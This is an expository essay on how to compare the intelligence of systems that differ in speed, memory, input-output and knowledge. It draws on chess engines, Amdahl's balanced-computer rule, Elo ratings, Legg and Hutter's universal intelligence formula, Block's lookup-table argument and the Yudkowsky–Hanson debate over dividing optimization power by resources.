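# Comparing the intelligence of systems that differ in speed, memory, input-output and knowledge

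## The four resources and how a chess engine uses them

Researchers usually judge a system's intelligence by what it achieves, such as the problems it solves, the games it wins and the questions it answers correctly. These achievements depend on how fast the system computes, how much it can hold in memory, how much information it can take in and give out, and what it already knows. A person, a chess engine and a language model differ widely in all four, and so can two copies of one engine on different machines. Some writers count these resources as part of a system's intelligence, while others give a system less credit for the same results if it used more resources. Others argue that sufficiently general minds differ only in resources and knowledge, and sceptics argue that no single ranking of intelligence exists.

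A small case shows the difficulty. Two chess programs play a long match and finish level. One ran on a telephone, the other on a supercomputer. Which is smarter? By results they are equals, yet the program on the telephone did as well with a tiny fraction of the computing, and it is tempting to give it the higher mark for that. Whether it would also win if both programs ran on the same machine is a separate question, and the match does not settle it. (Psychologists use the term "practical intelligence" for everyday know-how, which is a different subject.)

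### Speed, memory, input-output and knowledge

Speed is the number of elementary computing steps a system carries out per second, including steps done in parallel. Engineers measure it in instructions or operations per second. Chess programmers use a coarser unit, nodes per second, where a node is one position the program examines in its search. On the best hardware, Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins computer championships, can search over 500 million nodes per second. Comparing different programs by nodes per second can be misleading, because one program may do far more work at each node than another. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, states that the same version plays better when it searches more nodes per second, but that a difference in node counts between versions has no bearing on which is stronger.

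Memory is how much information a system can hold and change while it works on a task. The unit is the bit, or the byte of eight bits. Stockfish keeps most of its working data in a table whose size the user chooses, 16 megabytes by default.

Input-output bandwidth is the number of bits per second a system can receive from the world or send to it. A video camera supplies millions of bits per second, while a person typing supplies a few dozen at most.

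Knowledge is task-relevant information that the system stored before the task began, whether someone wrote it in or the system learned it. It is also measured in bytes, although a byte count is a poor guide to its usefulness. An extreme example is the set of tables giving the correct result for every chess position with seven pieces. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports 423,836,835,667,331 such positions and a total table size of 18.4 terabytes, which is about a third of a bit per position.

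Memory and knowledge have the same unit and often sit on the same chips, but memory holds what a system gathers during a task, while knowledge is what it already has when the task begins. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the engine clears its table of searched positions, along with anything else it gathered during the previous search, when a new game starts. The cleared data counts as memory. The file of numbers the engine uses to evaluate positions stays the same, so it counts as knowledge, even though the computer copies it into working memory to use it. Recent versions of Stockfish also correct their evaluations using patterns met during the search, which is a kind of learning but falls under memory because it happens within the task. The classification also depends on what the task is. Notes left over from the previous move are memory if the task is a whole game but knowledge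 if it is a single move, so anyone comparing two systems has to say which task is meant.

The four resources do nothing without a program, the procedure that turns speed, memory, input and knowledge into decisions. The program is a fifth factor, and an odd one because it has no unit and can't be doubled. We can see its effect by changing the program while keeping the four resources fixed. For example, a program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names from the top needs half a million comparisons on average to find one. On the same computer and with the same list, a program that checks the middle name, discards the wrong half and repeats needs about 20.

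### Amdahl's rule for a balanced computer

Computer engineers have long described machines by speed, memory and input-output. Kung (1985) characterised a processor by the operations it performs per second, the words it exchanges with the outside per second, and the words of local memory it has. Kung called a processor balanced for a given computation if it spends as much time on input and output as on computing.

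An older and cruder guide comes from Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM. In the textbook wording from a newsgroup exchange with Gruen (1994), a machine that executes a million instructions per second is balanced when it has one megabyte of memory and one megabit per second of input-output, and the three should grow together. In *Petascale Computational Systems*, Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005) applied the rule to a machine with a million billion operations per second. It would need a petabyte of memory and 100 terabytes per second of input-output, which at the time meant a million disks. Buyers were unlikely to install that many, and Bell, Gray and Szalay concluded that the processors would spend most of their time waiting.

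Amdahl's input-output figure has stronger support than his memory figure. Flynn (1991), in *Amdahl's Rule*, reports asking him by telephone how he arrived at them. Amdahl based the input-output figure on measurements. Programs on IBM's 709 and 7090 computers used about one bit of input-output per instruction, and a two-month study at the Livermore laboratory gave values between 1.01 and 1.2. The memory figure partly reflected what memory cost for the 709 series, and Amdahl later found two megabytes more reasonable. He also recalled that when IBM's System/370 machines reached their limit of 16 megabytes of memory, faster processors got no more work done.

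A system short of one resource may gain nothing from more of another, so a ranking by speed alone can be badly wrong. The right balance of resources also depends on the task. Bell and colleagues mention SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, as a task that suits machines executing 100,000 or more instructions for each byte they take in or send out. They put most scientific tasks well below 10,000. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) describes how the cost of computing on a chip fell over the decades faster than the cost of moving data on and off it. It treats balance as a relation between what an application requires and what a machine supplies.

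Amdahl's definition of input-output includes traffic with the machine's own disks and tapes. A narrower definition, which includes only traffic with the outside world, is better for comparing whole systems. His rule also omits knowledge.

### One move of a chess engine

A chess engine uses all four resources to choose a single move, and its operator can adjust most of them separately. In Stockfish, one setting controls the number of processor threads (speed), another controls the size of the table of searched positions (memory), and two more specify the files that hold its evaluation and its endgame tables (knowledge). Stockfish has no setting for input-output bandwidth because communicating a chess move takes very little data.

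The engine first receives its input, a line of text that lists the moves so far, each in the form "e2e4", and reconstructs the position from it.

The engine then generates the legal moves. This takes little knowledge. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the rules of chess fit on a postcard. It does take speed, though a good program needs less of it. Modern engines record where each kind of piece stands as a 64-bit number, with one bit per square. They can then work out in two machine cycles how far a rook can slide along a rank before it meets a piece of its own side. The strongest chess computers of the 1980s and 1990s had special circuits for this sort of work, but ordinary 64-bit processors have since removed much of that advantage.

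Next, the engine looks ahead. In practice it cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick a winning one, because the number of positions is astronomical, as Marsland (1997) points out in *The Anatomy of Chess Programs*. So the engine stops at some depth, gives each position there an estimated score, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its own best move. This procedure is called minimax. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking ten half-moves ahead (five by each player) means examining about 2.8 million billion positions, which would take 64 days at 500 million positions per second.

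Alpha-beta search gets the same answer while examining far fewer positions. Suppose the engine has established that move A is worth 3 to it, whatever the opponent does. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to move B holds B down to 2. The other replies can't raise B's value above 2, so the engine skips them. If it tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the usual number of moves per turn. Regan estimates that in practice it examines about 6 moves per turn instead of 30 to 40. Searching ten half-moves ahead then means examining roughly 60 million positions, which takes an eighth of a second on the same hardware, so the whole gain comes from the program.

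Current engines go further and skip lines that merely look unpromising. According to the Stockfish developers' figures, version 15.1 examined the equivalent of about 1.5 moves per turn at great depth, so a search to a nominal depth of 50 half-moves covers about 640 million positions. This pruning discards more than 90% of the moves and, unlike alpha-beta, occasionally discards a short forced mate that a plain minimax search would have found at a lower depth.

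Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the engine stores its search results in a hash table, which takes up most of its memory. It computes a 64-bit number for each position from a fixed set of random codes, one for every kind of piece on every square and a few more for details such as castling rights. This number determines where in the table the position belongs. When a position recurs, the engine can look up the earlier result instead of searching again, provided the earlier search went deep enough. *Transposition Tables* (2026) describes a ten-byte entry that holds the best move found, the score from the search, the evaluation before the search, the depth, part of the 64-bit number to check that the entry matches the position, and a few bits of housekeeping data. The default 16 megabytes therefore hold about 1.6 million positions.

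A fast engine searches that many positions very quickly, so Stockfish's developers recommend a larger table for longer games and for more processors. For a game with one minute per side, they suggest 64 megabytes on one thread and 512 on eight. For three minutes per side on one thread, they suggest 192. The recommended memory grows in proportion to the number of positions searched, much as in Amdahl's rule.

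At the end of each line it searches, the engine uses knowledge to score the position. Older programs added up values that experts had chosen, such as 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight and around 500 for a rook, and adjusted for factors such as king safety and piece mobility. Stockfish dropped its expert-chosen values in August 2023 and now relies wholly on a small neural network. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by a network from Leela, another strong engine. The experts' values and the network's weights are both knowledge, though the values looked like part of the program because they were in the code.

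Using knowledge takes time. The network evaluates a position in less than a microsecond, but the engine has to evaluate an enormous number of them. Stockfish played much better with a network than with the handwritten formula, even though it typically searched only about half as many positions per second.

Two further stores of knowledge cover the beginning and the end of the game. An opening book lists recommended moves for early positions, and an engine that finds its position in the book can reply without searching. An older version of Stockfish had experimental support for such books, according to Debian's manual page *STOCKFISH(6)*. The current settings have no option for one, so any book moves now have to come from the software around the engine.

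Endgame tables are more thorough, since they contain the true result of every position with few enough pieces. If the position on the board is in the tables, Stockfish searches only the moves that keep the win or the draw. Otherwise, it can still reach table positions during its search and take their values from the tables. The tables grow steeply with the number of pieces. Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* gives 939 megabytes for three to five pieces together, about 149 gigabytes for six and nearly 17 terabytes for seven (in binary units, hence the small difference from Lichess's figure).

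These tables follow entirely from the rules, so a fast enough machine could work out any entry on the spot. The tables store the results of computation done in advance, and much of what counts as knowledge in chess is likewise the stored result of earlier computation. Such results can help even against very strong opponents. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had tabulated the endgame of king and queen against king and rook for the chess computer Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against the table's defence. Browne failed, but after much study he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last the rules allowed.

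### Five bits per move

After its search, the engine outputs only its move, which carries very little information. Chessprogramming wiki's *Branching Factor* gives an average of 35 to 38 legal moves per position. Picking one of 35 equally likely moves takes log₂ 35 bits, or about 5.1. When the Chessprogramming wiki encoded a sample of human games by recording each move's place in the list of legal moves, the moves averaged 5.11 bits. Some moves are more likely than others, so more efficient schemes can use fewer bits. *Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move* (2024) describes one.

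In a game of 40 moves, an engine takes in about 200 bits and gives out another 200, or 25 bytes each way. The text format it really uses takes several times more, but not enough to affect the comparison. If the engine searches for ten seconds per move at 500 million positions per second, it examines five billion positions to produce five bits. That is one bit of input-output for each billion positions, each of which takes many instructions, whereas Amdahl's programs used one bit for each instruction. Even SETI@home used far more input-output relative to its computation than the engine does.

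A wider channel to the board would therefore not help an engine. Chess is good for studying speed, memory, knowledge and programs, but almost useless for studying how much input-output bandwidth matters. A task such as driving in traffic would be a far better test of that.

### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating. The scale rests on one assumption, that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and if d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

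expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For equal players, d is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. For a player rated 200 points higher, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. That player can expect about 76 points from 100 games. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

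The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating of 2,800 therefore means something only within a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through common opponents. In the human pool, the grandmaster title requires 2,500, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014. Engines have their own pools, with ratings far above 3,000, but human and engine ratings can no longer be compared well, because people win or draw against the best engines too rarely for anyone to measure the gap.

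Draws compress the rating differences between top engines. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better engine, but it scores 58.5 out of 100, which the formula converts to a lead of only about 60 rating points. If testers start the games from positions that favour one side, fewer games end in draws and the rating gap between the same two engines widens.

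It is harder to tell which resources produced a rating. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Its top rating jumped in 2008 by an amount that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates with four years of ordinary progress. The association had just moved some of the programs from a computer with a 1.2 gigahertz processor and 256 megabytes of memory to one with a 2.4 gigahertz processor and 2 gigabytes. At the same time, a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large jump at about that time, though a smaller one, so the new program and the new computer probably both contributed.

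An Elo rating therefore applies to a program together with its budget, the amount of each resource that the testers allowed it. The telephone and the supercomputer have equal ratings in this sense, and the formula cannot show how much the program and the machine each contribute.

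## The view that resources count as part of intelligence

Some researchers think that intelligence, like an Elo rating, belongs to a program and its machine together. On their view, a system's results determine how intelligent it is, whether they come from a clever program, a fast processor or a huge store of facts. The telephone and the supercomputer that tied are then equally good at chess, and the telephone is not rated higher for having weaker hardware. If the telephone's program starts to win on a faster telephone, the new system is smarter than the old one. A mind like a human one that runs much faster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, would also be smarter than the human it resembles.

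Intelligence tests for people already count some resources as part of intelligence. As *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes, the modern Stanford-Binet test has separate parts for knowledge and working memory, and a good memory does not lower a person's score. But the paper adds that memory and arithmetic tasks, once hallmarks of intelligence, are trivial for a machine and seem to reveal nothing about its intelligence. A defender of the view therefore needs a measure that also works for machines.

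### A score made of speed, memory and bandwidth

At a 2006 meeting on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, one researcher proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and bits of sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, described the proposal in *Effortless Technique* (2007), without naming the researcher, and again in *Optimization* (2008). Both times, Yudkowsky objected that an agent that needs more of these resources for the same task is less intelligent.

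The list is close to Amdahl's three quantities for a balanced computer, except that it leaves out output. Three numbers can rank two machines only if one machine leads on all three or someone decides how much memory a given amount of speed is worth. The list also omits knowledge and the program, so a supercomputer that picks legal chess moves at random would score higher than a phone running Stockfish, even though it would lose practically every game to the phone.

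Years later, a reader of Yudkowsky's post defended the proposal, arguing that the researcher had been describing a "vector of intelligence" in line with the scaling hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that neural networks keep becoming more capable as developers give them more computing, data and adjustable parameters, without needing fundamentally new programs. In the reader's view, Yudkowsky had changed the subject to efficiency by adding the words "to accomplish the same task".

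The defence has some force, because if developers build all their systems in much the same way, the programs hardly differ and most of the difference in results must come from resources. The random chess player is then no counterexample, because nobody would build it. But the scaling hypothesis is largely about the computing used in training, which ends up as stored knowledge, whereas cycles per second describe a running system. Even on the most generous reading, the list is an account of what makes systems capable, and someone still has to measure how capable they are to find out whether it is right.

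In an earlier reply to the same post, a commenter argued that two agents that accomplish the same task are equally intelligent, and that one agent's use of extra memory matters no more than its use of extra styrofoam peanuts would.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter expressed this idea mathematically. They start by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent takes an action, and the cycle repeats.

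In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A right guess earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing none and guessing two each win a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

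Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
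- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a complex one with a 10-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.1. A specialist with an expected reward of 0 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one scores about 0.001.

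This is roughly what happens to Deep Blue, the IBM chess supercomputer. It was extremely fast, but it did well in only one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation. In this formula, resources raise an agent's score only by improving its results.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A test would mark 58 wrong, even though a certain polynomial fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

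The formula is a definition that can't be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment. Choosing a different reference computer can also change which of two agents ranks higher, though Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment in E consistent with what it has seen and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI because it needs unlimited resources, but its score isn't reduced for using them.

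### "Superfluous, or wrong"

The lack of any deduction was deliberate. Several earlier definitions had mentioned limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong".

If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition of intelligence does not need to mention them. Every agent then has to work within limits, and its results already reflect them.

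Legg and Hutter argue that definitions that make limited resources part of intelligence are wrong if the limits turn out to be avoidable. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it were not intelligent because they no longer had to economise. Legg and Hutter make the same complaint about a definition by W. D. Smith that admits only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems as well, they argue, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

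Legg and Hutter's best example is a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. We would find the rat more remarkable than the human, but we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate property, which they call the "efficiency of intelligence" and regard as a key goal of AI research.

The rat example is persuasive, at least about ordinary usage. The argument that limits are superfluous has a gap, because Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how long an agent takes to think. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that learns from few examples scores higher because it wastes fewer turns, but an agent loses nothing by thinking for a million years about each turn. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring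 Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents with the same behaviour get the same score even if one of them needs so much computing that in practice it would never act.

They considered two fixes. The first gives the agent unlimited time and adjusts its reward for the resources it used. They call this seriously flawed, because an agent can exploit it by acting at random and extremely fast. An agent that earns 0.5 in ten seconds gets 0.05 per second, whereas one that acts at random and earns 0.01 in a millisecond gets 10 per second. The second sets a time limit and counts only what the agent earns within it. Preferably, the environment also keeps changing while the agent thinks, as traffic does.

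If resources count as part of intelligence, a time budget should be set in seconds, so that a faster chip gets more done before time runs out. Schaul and colleagues would rather measure time in something like processor instructions, so that the result does not depend on the hardware. A faster chip then gives no advantage, and speed no longer counts as part of intelligence. Seconds are the better unit for predicting how a system will do in the world, where it may have only a few seconds to avoid an oncoming car, however fast its processor is.

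### Block's lookup table

If intelligence depends only on results, a system could in principle be intelligent just by looking up every result. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine, which the philosopher Ned Block uses to argue that the way a system produces its behaviour matters too.

The machine's task is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of conversations that people could type is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.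 When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness came from the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. The argument applies to robots as well as to machines that converse by typing. If a robot's senses deliver a finite number of possible pictures, as a digital camera does, programmers could in principle list its responses to every sequence of them.

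Legg and Hutter accept the case. An agent with a very high score works well in a huge range of environments, and they "simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Their disagreement with Block is partly about what "intelligent" means. Block uses the word to mean having thought or reason at all, and says explicitly that he doesn't mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Someone could therefore agree that the machine has no thoughts and still rank it above most people as a conversationalist. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

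The obvious complaint is that nobody could build it. Block does the sum himself. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 of them. That makes 10^1,500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that the programmers could save space with a small vocabulary, or by imitating someone who gets bored and stops listening. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence". (Strictly, the table is knowledge rather than memory.)

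Block's reply relies on an imaginary case, which can refute a claim about what a word means but is a much weaker objection to a method for comparing real systems. No real machine can get through an hour of free conversation by lookup alone, so one that succeeds must be doing something more. Success is weaker evidence of this when the range of possible inputs is smaller. A chess engine with endgame tables never throws away a win or a draw in seven-piece endings, and it hardly has to search. Testing it only on such endings would show nothing about how well it plays the rest of the game.

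The definition of intelligence could also include the size limit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the computing needed. Block replied that a cut-down lookup machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and that people might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. Either way, the definition now depends on how the system works inside, which is all Block wanted to establish.

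### Memorising and knowing

A proposal from April 2026 draws the line by looking at how a system's size grows. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence density as

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the number of bits needed to describe its program and stored data. Outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting another. A system memorises if C has to grow along with the outputs. It knows a subject if C stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit.

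A multiplication table of the 81 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, at about 7 bits each, takes 567 bits. Its density is log₂ 81 / 567, or about 0.011. Adding rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits takes another 100 bits or so, which brings C to about 667 bits and lets the system multiply numbers of any length. For two 100-digit numbers there are about 10^200 possible questions, so log₂ N is about 664 and the density is about 1. The density keeps rising as the numbers get longer, because C stays the same. The density of a lookup table instead falls as its inputs get longer. Block's machine would need more than 10^400 bits for conversations of just 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, so its density is practically zero.

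A chess engine's endgame tables grow with each additional piece, which is memorising in Choi's sense, but its search procedure stays the same size however many pieces are on the board.

Choi's test captures a real difference, but it is an awkward way to defend a definition of intelligence by results. A table and an algorithm can get opposite verdicts even if they give identical answers to every question anyone will ever ask, because the verdict depends on how they would answer questions beyond those. Every real computer also runs out of memory if the numbers are long enough, though Choi treats such limits as engineering constraints that don't affect the algorithm's scope. Block had already responded to a similar argument, that people could converse for ever if they had unlimited memory, by saying that it requires a theory of which inner mechanism does what.

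The mathematics also assumes that all those products are independent, which is doubtful because they come from the same hundred or so basic facts and rules. Choi acknowledges that if independence comes in degrees, the density of a fixed algorithm stays roughly constant instead of rising without limit, although a lookup table's density still falls towards zero. Density also can't be used to judge which of two systems is smarter. On a fixed task, a single logic gate, with a density of 0.25, scores higher than a human brain. The formula ignores speed, so an algorithm that takes a century per answer scores the same as one that takes a second.

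### Achievement and power

Counting every achievement as intelligence also implies that the most powerful people are the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He was then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

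A narrower definition of intelligence, such as skill with abstract concepts and shapes, avoids this result, but the most powerful people aren't the best at this. Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world." He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

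One reader replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power without being the only one, and asked whether a politician with ten more IQ points would be more effective and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reply is plausible, but it gives up the definition, since an input to achievement is not achievement itself. Another reader thought the gap would be much smaller for AI, because thousands of near-identical copies of a model could pursue a goal together without first having to win anyone's trust.

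Legg and Hutter's formula handles Stalin's case better than their informal definition does. The formula puts every agent into the same environments, each starting with an empty history, and adds up the results. Stalin would have to begin without a party, a police force or an army, and in most of the environments there would be no one to command. His actual career is a result from a single environment, in which he held a position that others never had the chance to hold.

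But this answer depends on putting the army in the environment and the brain in the agent. The skull is a convenient border for people, but machines have no equivalent. A telephone that sends its chess positions to a rented supercomputer plays as well as the supercomputer. It is a superb player if the rented processors count as part of the agent, but if they count as part of the environment, it is a mediocre player relaying a stronger player's moves, like the man between the two grandmasters. Legg and Hutter describe the roles of agent and environment without specifying the boundary between them, so whoever measures a system has to decide which resources belong to it.

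## The view that resources count as a cost

Once someone has decided which resources belong to a system, they can also lower its score for using them. The telephone that tied with the supercomputer at chess then ranks higher because it used fewer resources, and a faster processor raises a system's score only if it improves the results enough to outweigh the penalty for using it.

### The wrong side of the ledger

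Yudkowsky argues that processor cycles and memory should be counted as resources spent. The 2006 proposal to measure intelligence by speed, memory and bandwidth reminded him of a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, which he quotes in *Optimization*. Dijkstra thought that anyone who counts lines of code should regard them as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced", and that the usual practice entered them "on the wrong side of the ledger". If two programs do the same job, the shorter one is usually better, since someone has to write and check every line.

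Yudkowsky's main example is natural selection. It produced butterflies, which engineers couldn't yet build, so on results alone evolution would still be ahead. But it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species and a vast amount of time. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers use far less time and material and are catching up fast. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he adds that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology.

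### Optimization power

To set results against costs, one needs a number for the results. Yudkowsky uses a quantity he calls optimization power, which depends on how rare equally good outcomes are. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains the calculation. Take all the possible outcomes, and count those that the system would like at least as much as the one it achieved. If there are N possible outcomes and k of them are at least that good, then

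optimization power = log₂(N / k) bits.

Suppose a driver leaves a depot to deliver parcels in ten towns and wants the shortest route. The driver can visit the towns in 3,628,800 different orders. If the driver picks the fourth shortest, k is 4, N / k is 907,200 and the optimization power is about 19.8 bits. The shortest route would score 21.8 bits, and a route in the middle of the ranking would score 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of routes that score at least that high, so a driver who picks an order at random has about one chance in 1,024 of scoring 10 bits or more.

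Miles saved and chess games won have no common unit, so Yudkowsky compares how rare the results are. This lets him compare minds that want different things, as long as he knows what they want. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses counts as an achievement of 30 bits if a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky would credit a system with a preference only if doing so makes events easier to predict. The measure also requires deciding how to count the outcomes, which is hard if they vary continuously, as one reader pointed out. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

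A rare outcome can also be easy to reach. A reader named Toby compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, all the bits have to be the same. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Millions of times more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but composing a song is much harder than repeating one digit. Yudkowsky replied that repeating a digit looks easy only to someone who has already thought of the short program that does it. A mind that could only try outputs at random would find it harder than producing a song.

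Optimization power also doesn't reflect effort. The driver could get the full 21.8 bits by working out the length of every route, which means looking up about 36 million distances. A reader of *Optimization* noted that if resource use is ignored, this kind of exhaustive search usually comes out as the best algorithm. The driver could instead always go to the nearest remaining town, which takes only 55 lookups. If the resulting route is in the best thousandth of all routes, this method gets about 10 bits.

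### Hanson's production function

Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. The exhaustive driver then gets 0.0000006 bits per distance looked up, and the lazy driver gets 0.18, 300,000 times as much. That seems reasonable for these two methods, but the ratio has no upper limit. A driver who picks an order at random looks up no distances and still scores 1.4 bits on average, so that driver's ratio is infinite. Schaul and colleagues found the same loophole when they considered adjusting an agent's reward for the resources it used.

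When Yudkowsky repeated the suggestion on 28 October 2008, the economist Robin Hanson, who also had a background in AI, objected that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, a rule that gives a system's output on a task for any combination of inputs. For a chess engine it might be

strength = f(speed, memory, knowledge, program).

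Economists then work out how much the output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same. This rate is a partial derivative. The engine's partial derivative with respect to memory would be the rating points it gains per extra megabyte, with the same processor and files.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* He agreed that division was "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample in which one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations. Another, working on the same kind of task with the same aims, gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought that one of them, probably the second, might be much better designed.

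A rough calculation supports this. Blind guessing needs about 2^40 tries, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target. If each try took a single operation, the first mind would do no better than chance. A blind guesser would reach only about 41 bits with two trillion tries, and would need about a million billion billion tries to hit an 80-bit target.

Even so, one result from each mind is weak evidence. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows how each would do with the other's resources. The first mind might reach 90 bits with another trillion operations, and the second might fail completely with only one trillion. Finding out would require each mind's performance curve, which shows how its results change as one resource varies and the others stay fixed. Each curve is a slice through Hanson's production function.

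Yudkowsky was not convinced that partial derivatives were much of an advance. A partial derivative divides a small gain in output by a small increase in a resource, and he asked whether that was much less naive than dividing the totals. It is less naive, at least for deciding whether to buy more computing. The blind guesser averages about 40 bits per trillion tries over its first trillion, but the next trillion adds just one bit, and the buyer needs the second figure. Neither figure measures how smart the guesser is, though, and Hanson himself acknowledged the problem of identifying which of a system's inputs and features count as its intelligence.

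Yudkowsky also doubted that economists' tools suited the products of thought. Dividing output by resources works best when both come in interchangeable units, like sacks of flour or processor cycles. But two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and an essay that draws on a thousand memories doesn't use any of them up. It isn't obvious how many resources such an essay took or how much its writer produced.

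Yudkowsky ended by conceding that comparing engineers with evolution shows only which of them would do better with the same resources. This ranks them but doesn't give a quantity of intelligence, and he wrote that he "might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences". In a partial ordering, some pairs have no ranking, as when one mind does better with few resources and the other does better with many. He admitted that dividing by total resources was mostly a way of telling people to pay attention to resources.

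Yudkowsky's later work is closer to Hanson's approach. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about whether an AI could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. It identifies the key issue as how much smarter an AI would become by using its thinking to improve itself.

### Twice the results for three times the resources

Defining intelligence as optimization power divided by resources has another odd consequence. Suppose engineers double an AI's power by tripling its resources. By this definition, the upgrade cuts the AI's intelligence by a third. After ten such upgrades, the AI has 1,024 times its original power and 59,049 times its original resources, so its intelligence would be less than 2% of what it was, even if it could now outwit everyone on Earth.

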